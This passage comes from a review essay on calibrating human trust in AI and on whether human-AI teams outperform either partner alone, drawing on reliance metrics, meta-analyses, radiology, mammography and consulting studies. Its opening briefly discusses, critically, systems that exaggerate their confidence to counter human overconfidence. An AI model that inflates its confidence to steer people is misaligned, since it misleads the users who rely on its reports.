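This reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. A warning that automatic inspection is now right only half the time gives people a reason they can check, but cartoon eyes do not. A planner that stays silent to preserve people's attention may lead them to think it has found no problem. Exaggerating a machine's confidence to offset a person's overconfidence can improve decisions, but it misleads the person. Human-aligned calibration can pursue the same goal with accurate figures. Liang and colleagues likewise argue that cars should present their time budgets as uncertain estimates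 and make their limitations clear.

The risk remains even when intentions are honest, because these systems measure people's trust against the machine's estimate of its own ability. If a robot's model leaves out the ice ahead, a supervisor who rightly hesitates will appear to trust the robot too little, and the system may try to increase that trust. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in situations new to the machine.

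## Whether better-calibrated trust makes teams perform better

Systems that correct a person's trust are worth building only if better calibration leads to better results. Testing this requires measuring both how well people's trust matches what the AI can do and how the team's results compare with those of the person alone and the AI alone. Many studies lack at least one of these measurements.

### Why questionnaires cannot show calibration

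Researchers often measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 5 can't be compared with an accuracy of 84%, because no point on the scale represents how much trust the system deserves. The rating is also a single figure for the whole system, so two people who both choose 5 may rely on the AI in different cases, one mostly when it is right and the other mostly when it is wrong.

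Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't establish whether it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who each rated a system they chose. People who trusted their system more also tended to believe more strongly that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). Those who believed this more strongly reported relying on the system more (0.60). But Rehman had no data on how well the systems performed, and acknowledges that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration. Someone who trusts a system far too much will probably feel that it deserves this trust, so a group with badly excessive trust could give the same answers as a well-calibrated one.

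Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and six measured calibration, with some using more than one method. They counted 121 of the 140 studies as reporting positive results, but many of them can't show that the team did better than both the clinician and the AI alone. Of the 67 studies of diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how well the AI did alone. In the other 31, a team that did better than the clinician could still have been worse than the AI.

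### Measuring reliance from decisions

Behavioural measures compare each decision with the right answer. The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that they reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used such measures and found little agreement on which to use.

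Both rates can mislead, because a person may give the same answer as the AI without relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Their two ratios cover only the cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

*relative AI reliance* = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

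*relative self-reliance* = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

This invented table covers 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

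The person alone gets 70 right, the AI gets 80 and the two together get 78. The person agrees with 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejects 8 of its 80 right ones, an underreliance rate of 10%. In ten of those 14 cases, the person had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so these rates don't show that the person accepts almost anything. Relative AI reliance (12/20) and relative self-reliance (6/10) are both 60%, so the person shows no particular bias towards the AI. Someone who ignored the AI completely would still have an overreliance rate of 50% (10/20), but a relative AI reliance of zero.

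This team's total is 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance. If self-reliance stays at 60%, AI reliance has to rise above 70% for the team to beat the AI's total of 80.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72% to 69%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

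People who saw the highlighting got 53.9% of the reviews right before seeing the AI's advice and 56.3% after. The team therefore did better than either partner alone, as the AI got 50% right. But the researchers had chosen the reviews to produce that 50%, and the AI's normal accuracy was 86%. If the AI performed at that level while people's own accuracy and both ratios stayed the same, the team would get about 67% right, 19 percentage points below the AI alone.

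### Comparing people with a rational decision maker

The rates and ratios don't show how well anyone could have done with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an imaginary rational decision maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right in such circumstances, and picks the one more likely to be right. A real team that chooses between the two answers can't expect to do better.

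Guo and colleagues divide the gap between a team's performance and that of the rational decision maker into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the invented table, the person and the AI disagree on 30 questions. Suppose the AI is confident on 15 and gets 14 right, and is unsure about the other 15 and gets six right. The rational decision maker follows the AI when it is confident and the person when it isn't, which gives 14 + 9 = 23 right answers and a total of 83. The person in the table followed the AI on 16 of the 30 questions and got 18 right, for a total of 78, five fewer. Following the AI 16 times instead of 15 loses only 0.2 of a right answer on average if the person chooses the cases well. The other 4.8 are lost by following it on the wrong questions. The person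 relies on the AI about as often as they should but has poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations led to overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than the rational decision maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped very little. The main estimates probably exaggerate the shortfall, because the rational decision maker was tested on the same results it had learned from, but the conclusions held in a stricter check.

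In another experiment they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, knowing people's answers helped even the rational decision maker only slightly. The AI was so much better than the people that changing how much they trusted it could not have produced much complementarity.

### Average results across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the human or the AI, whichever was better alone, by 0.23. The table shows how the second comparison varied.

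| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the 73% the AI achieved by itself.

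If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, someone who always picked the right answer when either partner had it would score 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The improvement would probably be harder to achieve on the reviews, although the potential gain seems as large as on the birds. People who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question are close to guessing, and nobody can tell in advance which of their guesses will be right.

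Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change how well teams performed relative to the better partner working alone. This is discouraging because both are common ways of trying to calibrate trust. But the analysis did not measure whether trust had become better calibrated, so it doesn't show that calibration is useless.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same experiments and suggests one reason for their results. Most of the experiments did not tell people whether their decisions had been right, and the CAJA game showed that people learn where an AI fails from this feedback. Teams did somewhat better in experiments that gave it. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also received feedback and with losses when they didn't. The experiments also differed in other ways, so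 new experiments need to vary the feedback directly to test whether it caused these differences.

Newer AI has not removed the average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again in an almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies and extract the data, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35.

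Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Teams tended to perform better relative to their better partner when the person and the AI did different parts of the task (p = 0.031). This fits the case for dividing work, but the researchers treat it as a hypothesis to test.

### Counting the same evidence twice

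A person who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still double-count the evidence that the two of them share, as in the earlier example of a doctor and a machine that judged the same image. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published a mathematical model of this in November. Someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of a sum:

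person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Evidence here is the logarithm of the odds, so independent pieces can be added. It is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". Trust is 1 if the person gives the AI's evidence full weight.

Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time alone, an AI is right 63.8% of the time, and the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By Kong and colleagues' formula, the person's accuracy with the AI falls to 75.1% at full trust, because they count the shared evidence twice, but only to 75.8% at half trust. Half trust is less than the AI's accuracy seems to deserve, but it offsets some of the double counting. Someone who allowed for the overlap would weight the AI about an eighth as heavily as their own evidence and reach 76.1%.

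A better AI can do more harm. If the AI were right only 58.8% of the time, a fully trusting person would score 75.4%, slightly more than with the better AI. All these differences are below one percentage point, so in this example double counting matters mainly because it can turn a small gain into a small loss. If the AI becomes much stronger than the person, the model instead predicts that the team beats the person but loses to the AI alone.

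Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and then saw a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann studied the same two AIs on the same topics and estimated similar gains of 24 percentage points from GPT-4o and 16 from Llama.

People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that would be rational under the model. To estimate how much this hurt their performance, the researchers simulated a better-calibrated rule. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question.

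| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule | 87.7% | 78.1% |

With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while people followed it in 70%. Using the rule improved the team's performance by 2.6 percentage points, but the team still did slightly worse than the AI alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than people did. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule using only two numbers, whereas people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

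The rule also relied on each AI's accuracy on each question, which the researchers measured by asking it up to 50 times and which real chatbot users don't know. The simulation didn't change anyone's trust, so a real attempt at calibration could do better or worse. The data provide little evidence about double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

### Consultants, radiologists and mammograms

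Most of these experiments used online workers, who have little at stake and often no expertise. Studies of professionals give a better idea of how much harm misplaced reliance does at work, though they rarely measure trust itself.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's competence, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers designed another task to be beyond GPT-4's competence. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they read the notes carefully. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who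 had also received a short introduction to using it.

That introduction covered how to write good prompts, unlike the lessons on failure patterns described earlier. It may have made people more willing to use GPT-4 without helping them recognise a task it couldn't do. The experiment shows how much performance can suffer when people rely on an AI system outside its competency envelope. It doesn't show whether better-calibrated trust would have prevented this, because no group learned which tasks were beyond GPT-4.

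Radiologists in another 2023 experiment, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, made the opposite mistake and gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also did not allow for the overlap between the two. They diagnosed chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved the diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct their errors in using the AI's predictions, hospitals would usually do best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, as a deferral rule does, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

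The largest study tested a system that does divide the work. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish mammography screening trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas to guide the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores.

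In the trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results showed 44% fewer readings with AI.

The trial is strong evidence for the workflow as a whole, but it can't show what trust contributed. The AI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, gave them risk scores and marked where to look. Any of these could have raised detection even if the radiologists' trust was poorly calibrated. To isolate trust, a trial would have to give every radiologist the same scores, marks and workload, and vary only what they know about where the AI fails. This trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show complementarity.

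### When the person has little to add

A team can outperform its better partner only if the other partner is sometimes right when the better one is wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone because the two make different kinds of mistakes. The researchers combined the diagnoses by calculation, so the gain did not depend on any doctor knowing when to trust the AI.

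Even when both partners have something to add, knowing how far to trust each one separately may not be enough to make the team perform better. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that almost any fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts can do worse than the least accurate partner.

| Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Questions | Right answer |
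|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 15 | Yes |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | No |
| 20% | 20% | 60 | No |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. For instance, when the person says 60%, the answer is "yes" in 15 of 25 cases. Each partner alone gets 75 questions right. If they average their probabilities, the result is 40% whenever they disagree, so they answer "no" in those cases and get only 60 questions right. Following whichever partner is more confident gives the same result.

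Someone with a record of both partners' forecasts and the right answers could see that the answer is "yes" whenever the partners disagree, and so get all 100 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires data of this kind, or some assurance that the partners' errors are independent. The theorem is about what can happen in the worst case, and averaging often works well in practice. Under the theorem, the one safe way to collaborate is for one partner to make all the decisions and the other to overrule only when completely certain. Complete certainty is necessary because a calibrated partner who is 100% sure is always right, but one who is 95% sure may be wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree.

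Calibration helps less when the AI is better on every kind of case. The best policy is then to always accept the AI's answer, so well-calibrated trust can at best bring the team level with the AI. That would still be an improvement, since teams did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations in experiments where it was the stronger partner. If the AI is likely to be wrong and the person can't do the task either, recognising this won't produce a right answer. People who overruled language models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had this problem.

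Good calibration can also help less when time is short. In the opening example, a person who could identify all 20 hard cases but had time for only five would raise the team's score by 1.75 instead of 7.

### A less accurate AI can be a better teammate

If people have time to check only some of an AI's answers, developers may be able to help by changing where it makes its mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone. A right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses *m* and solving the task costs *s* in effort. If the person is right a proportion *a* of the time, accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least:

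*a* − *s*/(1 + *m*)

For a person who is always right, with *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, this threshold is 75%. Suppose one AI gets 87 of 100 cases right. It is 100% confident on 50 of them, all correct, and 74% confident on the rest. The person accepts the first 50 answers and solves the other 50 cases, so the team scores 50 + 25 = 75 points. Another AI gets only 85 cases right, but it is 100% confident on 70, all correct, and 50% confident on the other 30. The team now scores 70 + 15 = 85 points. The second AI's extra mistakes do no harm because they are all in cases the person solves.

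Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's score instead of their own accuracy, and tested two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, including loan decisions and hospital deaths. The expected score, which depends on the classifier's confidence in the right answer, rose in ten of the 12 comparisons. The points the team would have earned rose in only three, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight on real data. The people were simulated and never made a mistake when they solved a case themselves. The study shows that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, but its training method did not produce a better one on real data.
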